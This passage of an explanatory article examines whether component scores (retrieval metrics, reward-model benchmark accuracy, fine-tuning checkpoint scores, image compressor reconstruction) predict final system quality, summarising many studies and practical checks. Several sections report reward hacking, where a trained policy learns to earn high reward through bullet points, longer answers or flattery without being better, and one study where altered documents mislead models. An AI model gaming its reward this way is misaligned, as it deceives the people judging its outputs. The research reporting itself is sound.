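Suppose a list of five results has one relevant passage, whose probability is 0.9. If the other four are weak distractors with probabilities of 0.1 each, *P* is 0.18, *N* is 0.08 and UDCG is 0.54. If they are strong distractors with probabilities of 0.9 each, *N* rises to 0.72 and UDCG falls to 0.49. nDCG would be the same for both lists.

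To test the score, the researchers made ten sets of five passages for each question. They ranked the sets by outcome, with correct answers first, then refusals, then wrong answers, and checked how closely each retrieval score reproduced that ranking. Averaged over six models and five collections of questions, the correlation was 0.54 for nDCG and 0.64 for UDCG. Plain precision, the share of the five passages that are relevant, averaged 0.58 and beat nDCG in all 30 combinations of model and collection. A team could therefore get about a third of the improvement by counting relevant passages and ignoring their order.

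These correlations don't yet show that UDCG picks the better of two retrievers. The sets were random draws from the top 25 results, unlike what any retriever would return. Half contained no relevant passage, and the grading never counted an answer from those as correct, which makes it easier for any relevance-based score to do well. UDCG also needs the model's output probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

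Another of their experiments suggests that avoiding distractors mainly reduces wrong answers. The researchers picked the five best passages for each question, once by relevance alone and once by their utility measure. Switching to the utility measure raised Llama 70B's correct answers only from 78.4% to 80.2%, but it cut wrong answers from 9.5% to 3.0%, because the model declined more often when the answer was missing. For a company that would rather give no answer than a wrong one, avoiding distractors therefore matters more than accuracy figures suggest.

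Hua and colleagues propose a different measure, based on how much the passages reduce the model's uncertainty about the key words of its answer. They compare it with ordinary relevance scores, which correlated negatively with correct answers, at −0.525 for Phi-4 and −0.551 for Qwen. These figures cover only the questions on which random and retrieved documents led to different outcomes, so they don't show that relevance makes answers worse in general. For Phi-4, the random documents led to the better outcome on 186 of these 244 questions and the retrieved documents on 58. Relevance scores were always higher for the retrieved documents, so the correlation is (58 − 186)/244, or −0.525.

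Their own measure correlated at 0.320 for Phi-4 and picked the better set of documents 66% of the time, while always picking the random documents would have been right 76% of the time. The measure was more useful for choosing training data for a component that rewrites users' questions, where it raised answer accuracy by up to 9.4 points.

### When retrieval scores predict good answers

Samuel and colleagues' main finding is that retrieval scores are often a good guide, despite the reversals in their results. They averaged the scores for each of the 15 combinations over all topics and correlated α-nDCG with the coverage of the finished answers.

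| System | Multilingual reports | Short questions |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Three searches | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Ten searches | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Repeated searching | 0.29 | not tested |

On the report task, the link between retrieval scores and report quality weakens as the language model does more of the searching. A model that writes its own queries can make up for a weak retriever or fail to benefit from a strong one. The link also depends on which retrieval score is used. Topic by topic, ordinary relevance scores had almost no correlation with report coverage, while α-nDCG, which rewards finding different facts, had correlations of 0.26 to 0.56.

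Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Fundamental Design Decisions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, controlled recall directly by replacing the documents that contained the answer with distractors, step by step, until recall fell from 100% to zero. Accuracy generally rose with recall, by as much as 60 points on question answering and by 10 to 25 points on writing code. When they added five more distractors and shuffled the order, accuracy was mostly 2 to 6 points lower but followed the same trend.

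These results are compatible with the distraction experiments because the two sets of studies varied different things. Jin, Repantis, Hua and their colleagues held recall at 100% and changed only the distractors. Zhao and colleagues varied recall over its whole range, and each answer they added replaced a distractor. Neither design reproduces a real retriever swap, which usually changes recall by a few points and may also make the distractors harder.

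The range of retrievers matters for the same reason. The 15 combinations have α-nDCG scores from 0.35, for plain BM25, to 0.72, and much of the 0.81 correlation comes from including the weak ones. Among the ten combinations that score above 0.6, the correlation between α-nDCG and coverage in the one-search system is about −0.1. For nDCG for nuggets, the correlation among those ten is about 0.35, compared with 0.88 for all 15. Ten points are too few for a precise estimate, but the scores are clearly more useful for ruling out a poor retriever than for choosing between two good ones.

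Some studies correlate retrieval scores with answer quality question by question. *How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* (Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya, 2025) found correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.6. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) tested a telecoms company's system on 96 questions and found a correlation of 0.35 when recall counted the words of the reference text that the retriever had found, but only 0.05 when it counted whether the retriever had found the right document. Brabant warns that such correlations can partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. An easy question may get both good search results and a good answer, even if better search results would not have improved the answer.

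### Checks before a swap

The company with the policy assistant can test a new retriever with the questions it already has. It should run both retrievers at several values of k, such as 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20, because the new one may add near-misses at the k that suited the old one. Zhao and colleagues found that 5 to 10 documents worked best for question answering, while the best number for writing code ranged from 1 to more than 16. Schwartz and colleagues found that answers about scientific abstracts were best when k was close to the number of relevant documents, and that a larger k did less harm with simpler texts.

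If the system score falls, the company should next check whether the reader (the language model that answers from the passages) is the cause. It can take the questions for which both retrievers found the right passage and compare how many the reader answers correctly with each retriever. It should use only these shared questions because a better retriever also finds passages for harder questions, which could lower the reader's average even if the new distractors do no harm.

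For questions where the new retriever missed the passage with the answer, the company can add it by hand and see whether the assistant then answers correctly. It can also remove the passage from results that contain it and count how often the assistant gives a wrong answer instead of saying it doesn't know. If the company fine-tuned the reader on the old retriever's results, it should fine-tune it again on the new retriever's, because they differ from the results the reader was trained on. Jin and colleagues found that fine-tuning on results from a mixture of retrievers worked best, including with retrievers the model had not seen in training.

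The last comparison is with no retrieval. In the test with Reddit posts, all eight models did better without any posts than with one or five. On one of the question sets used by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini needed a recall of 0.4 to beat its score without retrieval, but on a set of trivia questions about well-known subjects it needed a recall of 1.0. On between 2.4% and 12.6% of the tasks, a model was right without the documents but wrong with every relevant document supplied.

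Newer models can still do worse with retrieval than without it if the documents are wrong. *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with reference documents altered to support a wrong answer. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 83.1% without retrieval to about 30% with the altered documents, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell only from 78.6% to about 75%. Recall would not reflect this problem if the labels still marked the altered documents as relevant.

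For the policy assistant, the score without retrieval should be close to zero, because the language model has no other access to the company's rules. If the score is 40%, many of the test questions must be answerable from general knowledge or by guessing, and the company needs harder questions before it can compare retrievers.

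## Choosing a reward model

If a new retriever makes the policy assistant worse, the company can switch back the next day. A poor choice of reward model is harder to undo, because developers often use the reward model to train the language model. They usually choose one by its accuracy on a public benchmark, since training a language model with every candidate would be expensive. That accuracy is a fairly good guide to how well a reward model will pick among finished answers, but a much poorer guide to how well it will work for training.

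### From preferences to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. Developers then train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. In the standard method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

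exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two rewards. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. A gap of one point between two rewards then corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher one.

The last step trains the language model, now called the policy. It writes several answers to each training prompt, and the reward model scores them. A policy-gradient algorithm (PPO, RLOO and GRPO are common ones) then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Most teams also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the policy maximises

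average reward − λ × drift

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and drift is the KL divergence, a measure of how much the policy's probabilities have changed.

Accuracy, the share of answer pairs a reward model ranks correctly, doesn't measure how far apart the two rewards are. It also depends on where the answers come from. On-policy accuracy uses pairs written by the policy being trained, while off-policy accuracy uses answers from elsewhere, as public benchmarks do.

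### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the distance between rewards matters a great deal in training. Suppose a policy has three possible answers to a question about parental leave and gives each a third of the time. Answer A is correct, B is vague and C is wrong. Two reward models rank them in that order, so both have an accuracy of 100%.

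| Reward model | A | B | C | Reward variance | Chance of A after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.107 | 37.9% |
| Narrow | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.00027 | 33.6% |

The simplest kind of policy has one adjustable number per answer, and a higher number makes the answer more likely. In a training step of size 1, the number for each answer changes by the answer's probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. A's number changes by ⅓ × 0.40 = 0.133 with the wide model and ⅓ × 0.02 = 0.007 with the narrow one. With very small steps and no drift penalty, both models eventually produce the same policy, but training takes 20 times as long with the narrow one.

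Reward variance is the average squared distance between an answer's reward and the policy's average reward for that prompt:

Var = E[(*r*(*x*, *y*) − E[*r*(*x*, *y*)])²]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer drawn from the policy, and E is the average over such answers. Answers that the policy almost never produces barely affect this average.

When the variance is low, all the likely answers earn nearly the same reward, so a small change to the policy hardly changes the average. The training objective is almost flat around the starting point, and the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each step, is close to zero. In principle the gradient could still grow quickly once training began. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't, because the higher derivatives are tiny too. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least

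constant × *V*^(−1/3)

where *V* is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. The constant depends on the gain wanted, the drift penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own. In the example, *V* is 400 times smaller for the narrow model, which raises the minimum time by a factor of 7.4. The actual factor of 20 is well above that.

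Their second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, and another that gets almost every pair wrong but makes training fast. The inaccurate model gives a high reward to a single good answer and ranks all the others backwards. The proof covers only the simple policy with one number per answer, and it assumes exact gradients, which real training has to estimate from samples. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models make training fast and others make it slow, so the theorem doesn't imply that accurate reward models are bad for training.

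Multiplying the narrow rewards by 20 would work in the three-answer example, but in real training it also multiplies the noise in the estimated gradient, and Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that it didn't change their results. A reward model can also use its full range of scores and still have low variance, if the big gaps are all between answers that the policy rarely writes. The same reward model could suit another policy that does write them. Razin and colleagues prove in their third theorem that different starting policies can need different reward models.

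### Six reward models and one policy

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" reward and trained five others to imitate it. The share of training prompts that came with pairs of Pythia's own answers ranged from all to none across the five. A sixth reward kept the true reward's ranking but squeezed the scores together, so it was perfectly accurate but had low variance. The team put all the rewards on the same scale and trained Pythia three times with each.

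The table gives each reward model's scores before training and its rank by gain in true reward after one epoch (one pass through the training prompts). The order in the last column is the only one consistent with the rank correlations that Razin and colleagues report.

| Prompts with Pythia's own answers | Off-policy accuracy | On-policy accuracy | Reward variance | Place by gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
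| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 | 3 |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% | 0.616 | 2 |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 | 1 |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.438 | 4 |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 | 6 |
| Squeezed true reward | 100% | 100% | 0.111 | 5 |

The gain in true reward had a correlation of −0.51 with off-policy accuracy and +0.83 with reward variance. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain than either alone, at 0.94.

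These figures depend heavily on the squeezed model. Without it, only five models remain, and the rank correlation with the gain is 0.6 for variance and −0.3 for off-policy accuracy. Those five models have the same order by variance as by on-policy accuracy, so they can't be used to tell which of the two matters. But the warning about off-policy accuracy doesn't depend on an artificial reward model. Moving from the 75% model to the 0% model, both ordinary reward models, raises off-policy accuracy by three points but drops the gain from second place to last, at least after one epoch.

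In the first couple of epochs, Pythia improved faster with an imperfect reward model than with the true reward, whose variance was only 0.256. But with longer training on an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell because of reward hacking, in which the policy learns to write answers that earn high rewards without being good. Reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy were especially prone to this.

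High variance can't make up for poor accuracy either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy tested, so a team choosing by variance alone would have picked it. Its own reward rose the most in training, but because it was inaccurate, it didn't produce the largest gain in true reward.

### What RewardBench 2 predicts

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores about 25%. They checked whether its scores predict how useful a reward model is in best-of-N sampling and in training.

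For best-of-N, reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. Each of 113 reward models picked its top-scoring answer from 16 candidates for each question in seven test sets, including maths, coding and factual questions. The researchers deliberately used a fairly weak model, a version of the open model Tulu 3 8B, to generate the answers. Stronger models got more of the 16 right, so the choice among them mattered less. A team with a strong model may therefore see a weaker correlation.

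They also trained the same Tulu model with PPO, using 17 reward models. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table shows seven of the runs. Best-of-16 and PPO results come from different sets of tasks, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Reward model started from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
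| Tulu 3 8B RL | Tulu and Skywork | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Nine reward models from the Tulu line, all trained on prompts like those used in PPO, had benchmark scores from 49.8 to just under 69. The policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, so an extra 19 points on the reward model benchmark led to no measurable improvement.

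Five more reward models scored above 65 but didn't match the policy, three because they started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and two because they had trained only on the Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those in PPO. Policies trained with these five scored between 54.5 and 58.5. Replacing the reward model that scored 49.8 with the one that scored 72.9 would raise the component score by 23 points but lower the policy's score from 60.2 to 54.5, close to its score before PPO. The reward model that scored 72.9, which is Llama-based, was also the best of all 17 in best-of-16 sampling.

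A reward model and a policy can be mismatched even when they come from the same broad family. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training, which Malik and colleagues call a difference in lineage. They repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker drift penalty, and the gap remained.

As with retrievers, the correlation depends heavily on which candidates the test includes. Across all 17 runs, RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results correlate at 0.72. Without the three reward models that scored below 45, the correlation is −0.72. The benchmark identifies very bad reward models, but among the decent ones here, those that didn't match the policy scored highest.

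These runs all start from the same policy, and the researchers report the best checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) from each run, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would still look good. They advise applying a top-scoring reward model's recipe to a model from the policy's own lineage, rather than downloading the reward model itself.

### Why best-of-N is more forgiving

In best-of-N, only the ranking of the N answers matters. The narrow reward model from the earlier example would score A only 0.02 points above B, but the user would get the same answer as with the wide one. Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model can do better at best-of-N than a perfectly accurate one, because it ranks every answer correctly and so always picks the best of the N. The same reward model can still be nearly useless for training.

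Best-of-N also leaves the policy unchanged, so a team can test a reward model on a sample of the policy's answers and expect later answers to be similar. Training changes the policy in whatever direction earns more reward. Suppose the reward model overrates an odd kind of answer that the policy produces once in a million attempts. A choice among 16 answers will almost never include one, but over thousands of training steps the policy may come to produce little else.

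### Older studies of accuracy and over-optimisation

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this problem, which they called reward model over-optimisation. As training pushes the reward up, the quality of the answers rises at first and can then fall. Gao and his colleagues used another reward model in place of human judgement, and many later studies copied the design. Over-optimisation concerns how hard a team optimises against one reward model, so it doesn't by itself show that a more accurate reward model would lead to worse answers.

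Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then used each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies for it. A proxy's accuracy correlated with the share of the possible gain that the policy achieved, at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO, but proxies with similar accuracy could still give quite different results.

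They also found that measuring accuracy on the policy's own answers did not consistently improve the prediction, which seems to contradict Razin and colleagues. The difference may come from how each team made its reward models. Flipping labels probably makes a reward model worse on answers from any source, so it matters less whose answers the test uses. Razin and colleagues varied how much of the policy's own writing the reward model had seen, which makes accuracy on the policy's answers differ from accuracy on other answers.

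In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained T5 models, which were already small and old by then, to answer factual questions, using reward models saved at different points in their own training. Moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies for relevance, factuality and completeness. They suggest that the most accurate reward models encouraged overfitting.

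The evidence for this is weak and all comes from one dataset. Three other reward models scored the results, with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%. They were hardly better than the most accurate reward models under test, which reached 69%, 77% and 70%. The study also searched many combinations of reward model and training length for the best result. When results are noisy, the winner of such a search will often be somewhere in the middle by chance.

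Reward variance might explain part of the pattern. In the relevance and completeness tasks, the best reward model gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one, but in the factuality task its rewards were less variable.

### What newer studies add

Benchmark accuracy has also failed to predict training results with newer kinds of reward model. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B were within a point of each other on three benchmarks, with RRM-32B slightly ahead on two. Each then trained the same Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

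The researchers looked for the cause in the reward models' written reasons. In one of their examples, a reward model correctly chooses a sympathetic reply for someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply uses bullet points. A policy can exploit a bias like this by adding bullet points to everything. RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices on the HelpSteer3 benchmark, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

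Training a reward model for accuracy alone can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B only for choosing the right answer, its HelpSteer3 accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct choices with unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. The comparison of policies involves only two reward models, and another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward model's reasons matched them. The result is still a useful warning, because the decline in reasoning could not be seen from the accuracy figures.

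*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar problem with answer length. When trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to earn higher rewards by writing longer answers. A 72-billion-parameter reward model kept lengths much more stable and produced a better policy. Scores on the original RewardBench tracked quality overall, but a higher score did not necessarily mean better results on ArenaHard, a test of difficult chat questions. Training can also reward flattery, as in the GPT-4o update covered later.

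The most encouraging results come from a benchmark that closely matched the job. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, trained policies with 17 reward models and tested them on questions about different cultures. The reward models' accuracy on a new benchmark of cultural questions explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, compared with less than 10% for a general multilingual benchmark. One would expect this if loss mismatch is part of the problem.

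Even a benchmark on the right topic may predict policy performance poorly. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of individual users' preferences as a faithful predictor of how policies perform. Its rank correlation with policy performance was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. Those correlations were higher than the older benchmarks' in the same tests, but the tests covered only six reward models, and a correlation across six models has to reach about 0.89 before it is unlikely to be due to chance.

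In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) explain that counting a reward model's errors is a poor way to judge it because some errors do no harm and a few help. A wrong reward has little effect on training if the policy almost never writes the answer that receives it, and a wrong reward for a mediocre answer can help.

Suppose the policy writes the correct answer A 5% of the time, the vague answer B 60% and the wrong answer C 35%, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The average reward is 0.35. By the same rule as before, the first step raises the number for B by 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 and the number for A by 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.03. The policy shifts towards the vague answer and can keep favouring it for a very long time. If the reward model mistakenly gives B a reward of 0, its accuracy falls to 83% (counting the tie between B and C as half), but B becomes less likely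 and the number for A rises by more.

Shang and colleagues used this idea to design accuracy measures that weight errors by the harm they do in training. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. The newer studies therefore support the 2024 work's narrow lesson that accuracy alone is not enough to choose a reward model, but none supports the claim that moderate accuracy is best.

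### Checks before training

If the reward model will only pick among finished answers, the full test is easy to run. The team generates N answers to each test question once, has every candidate reward model pick from the same answers, and compares the picks. If the reward model will be used for training, the team needs three further checks, because the benchmark score is a poor guide to how well a reward model will suit a particular policy.

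The team should first measure each reward model's accuracy on answers from the policy they are about to train. To do this, they sample pairs of answers to the training prompts and ask people to mark the better one in each pair. They need a fair number of pairs, because with 500, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about two points, and the five ordinary reward models in the Pythia experiment were all within seven points of each other. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was a better predictor when they used more than two answers per prompt.

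Measuring reward variance requires no human labels. The team can sample about ten answers per prompt, score them with each candidate and average the variance over the prompts. It must first put the candidates' rewards on the same scale, which it can do using a fixed set of answers from other models. Rescaling each prompt's rewards separately would not work because it would make all the variances equal. There is no agreed threshold, so this check is better for questioning a candidate whose variance is far below the others' than for picking the one with the highest.

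Finally, the team should do a short trial run with each remaining candidate, using the same prompts and settings. People, or tests with checkable answers, should judge the resulting policies. The reward itself is not evidence of quality, since it rose in both of the runs by Lai and colleagues. The team should also track answer length and save several checkpoints. A short trial favours reward models with high variance and may end before reward hacking appears. The team should therefore train the leading candidate's policy past the planned stopping point at least once before relying on that reward model.

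## Choosing a checkpoint from an earlier training stage

Developers also have to choose which model enters reinforcement learning (RL). They train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers comes next, followed by RL. Each stage starts from a checkpoint saved during the previous one, usually the checkpoint with the best score. But the next stage changes the checkpoint's parameters, so that score doesn't measure the model that users will get.

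### Fine-tuning scores before reinforcement learning

Large companies often give SFT and RL to separate teams with separate targets. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the checkpoint that scores best after SFT is also the best starting point for RL. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Qwen3 4B on worked maths solutions, varying the number and length of the solutions and the number of epochs. They then gave each model's checkpoints the same RL training. The component score was accuracy after SFT and the system score was accuracy after RL, both usually averaged over seven maths tests.

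In one set of Llama runs, accuracy after SFT explained 43% of the variation in accuracy after RL. Rank correlations for Llama and Mistral were between 0.69 and 0.78, so a higher score was usually a good sign. But some individual choices went badly wrong:

- **Reversal (Llama).** On one test, checkpoints trained on varied, unrepeated examples scored 5% lower after SFT than those trained on repeated examples, but 5.9% higher after RL.
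- **No transfer (Mistral).** Accuracy after SFT kept rising for four epochs, but accuracy after RL levelled off after two.
- **Reversal (Qwen3).** Repeated SFT raised accuracy well above the base model's, but after RL the fine-tuned checkpoints did worse than the base model that had skipped SFT.

Qwen3's best final result came after SFT on a mixture of very long and very short solutions, so SFT itself was not the problem. Repetition was not always harmful either, since in most experiments two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL. Kang and colleagues report the best result from at least four RL runs per recipe, which favours recipes whose results vary widely between runs.

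The likely cause is low reward variance, which also slowed training with some reward models. The RL algorithm samples 16 answers to each problem, and the model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong. Suppose checkpoint A always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, while checkpoint B solves every problem 40% of the time. A has the better score, 50% against 40%, but RL can't improve it. B gives a mixture of right and wrong answers to almost every problem, so RL can make the right ones more common. With rewards of 1 and 0, the reward variance on each problem is zero for A and 0.24 for B. Too much SFT on repeated or easy examples can make a model more like A by reducing the variety of its answers.

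Kang and colleagues therefore propose pass@64, the share of problems that a checkpoint solves at least once in 64 attempts. It is 50% for A and almost 100% for B. To estimate it, they sample *n* = 256 answers to a problem, count the correct ones, *c*, and calculate the chance that a random 64 of the answers include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. If four of a model's 256 answers to a problem are correct, its score on that problem is 1.6% for ordinary accuracy but 69% for pass@64.

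The paper's other measure is held-out loss, the model's error on SFT examples kept out of training. Over repeated epochs, this loss eventually rises even while test accuracy improves, and RL helps less when a checkpoint's loss is higher. The measure works only for comparing checkpoints trained on the same kind of data, because changing the data also changes the loss. The table shows how well each measure predicted the ranking after RL, with 10 to 17 checkpoints per row.

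| What varied in SFT | Model | Accuracy after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| | Mistral | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Later work confirms the reversal but gives less support for pass@k. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained 19 models on logic puzzles with different SFT objectives, then applied identical RL. For Qwen3-1.7B, the objective with the best accuracy after SFT gave the worst accuracy after RL. The ranking of objectives by pass@k didn't always match the final ranking either.

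Zhang and colleagues blame the mismatch between SFT, which uses solutions written by another model, and RL, which uses the model's own. Their remedy gives less weight to a word in an example if the model would be unlikely to continue the way the example does. This didn't always improve accuracy after SFT, but it raised Qwen3-8B's average on maths tests after RL from 35% to 41%.

More SFT can also help RL. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), results after RL rose sharply between 1,000 and 2,000 steps of SFT, peaked at around 3,000 and remained strong at 4,000. A checkpoint must produce some complete solutions before RL can reward them. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that small models could carry out every step of a task reliably, and so would have scored very well on a test of the separate steps, yet still fail to improve in RL because they never combined the steps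 into a full solution.

Qu also warns that pass@k can reward guessing. On questions with four options, random guessing has a pass@64 of almost 100%. A team should therefore check the reasoning in a sample of the correct answers.

### Base models trained on more text

Pretraining produces a base model, which usually scores better the more text it was trained on. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether this advantage survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned public checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and for each checkpoint they chose the rate that worked best on the instruction task.

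Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on general tests, roughly level with a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion. The fine-tuned scores are averages over three runs. Springer and colleagues did not find this reversal in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so in larger models it may appear only after training on far more text, or may not appear at all.

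The researchers attribute the reversal to models becoming more sensitive to parameter changes as pretraining continues. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, which damages some of what the model learned in pretraining. To measure this sensitivity, they pretrained much smaller models on different amounts of text and added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than this damage grows, but later the damage grows faster.

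A simple linear network shows why. It learns features of the data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength *σ* reduces the loss by *σ*², but noise added afterwards then costs an extra 2*dγ*²*σ*, where *d* is the width of the network and *γ* is the size of the noise. The net change in loss is

*σ*(2*dγ*² − *σ*)

If 2*dγ*² is 0.5, a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, but a feature of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Longer training adds weaker and weaker features, so eventually each new one raises the loss once the noise is present.

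*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) also found that longer pretraining can make OLMo less stable when fine-tuned, this time on maths problems. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) points to the learning rate, which developers usually lower during pretraining, so the amount of text may not be the main cause. In SmolLM3-3B, whose learning rate stays constant for most of pretraining, the damage from fine-tuning jumped just when the rate began to fall.

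The public OLMo checkpoints can't separate the two explanations, because the later ones had both been trained on more text and reached a lower learning rate. In experiments with smaller models, Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero by the end of every run and still found more damage after longer training. The final learning rate therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the longer runs also included more steps at low rates. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and comes mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

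Whether longer pretraining hurts the fine-tuned model also depends on how a team fine-tunes it. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reproduced the OLMo-1B decline with ordinary fine-tuning, which switches abruptly from the old training objective to the new one. With a smoothed transition, performance held steady or improved as pretraining got longer, and the final checkpoint gave the best result on one of the two instruction datasets. A team that sees this decline should therefore try changing its fine-tuning before giving up the longer-trained model. Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest learning rate that still does well on the new task, since lower rates preserved more of the model's general ability.

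### Image compressors and image generators

Many image generators contain two models trained one after the other. The first, a compressor, turns each image into a small grid of numbers, called a latent, and can turn latents back into images. The second, a diffusion model, learns to make new latents from random noise, and the compressor turns these into new images. The component score measures how well the compressor reconstructs images, and the system score measures the quality of the new images.

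Yao, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Reconstruction vs. Generation*, varied how many numbers the compressor stores at each point of the grid. They trained new diffusion models for each compressor, each for 80 epochs. They measured both scores by FID, a statistical distance between two sets of images that is lower when the sets are more alike. Some compressors also had "alignment" training, which keeps their latents similar to the features computed by DINOv2, an existing vision model.

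| Numbers per point | Alignment | Reconstruction FID | Generation FID, small diffusion model | Generation FID, large diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | no | 0.43 | 21.20 | 8.80 |
| 32 | no | 0.24 | 31.90 | 11.20 |
| 64 | no | 0.18 | 45.81 | 16.51 |
| 16 | yes | 0.56 | 19.25 | 8.49 |
| 32 | yes | 0.33 | 19.93 | 8.40 |
| 64 | yes | 0.23 | 29.86 | 13.24 |

Without alignment, every improvement in reconstruction made the generated images worse. This large reversal meets Wu and colleagues' stricter definition, because the diffusion models were trained from scratch on the new latents. The richer latents contain more information but are harder to learn. Larger diffusion models narrowed the gap between 16 and 32 numbers, but it was still noticeable at 1.6 billion parameters.

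The aligned compressor with 32 numbers beats the plain one with 16 on both reconstruction and generation, so better reconstruction doesn't have to make generation worse. But even with alignment, going from 32 to 64 numbers makes generation worse.

In *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) compared 13 published compressors. Reconstruction FID was almost uncorrelated with generation FID. Compressors that reconstructed pixels more accurately tended to give worse generation, with a correlation of about −0.8 between pixel accuracy and generation quality. The compressors differ in many ways, so this correlation doesn't show that pixel accuracy itself made generation worse.

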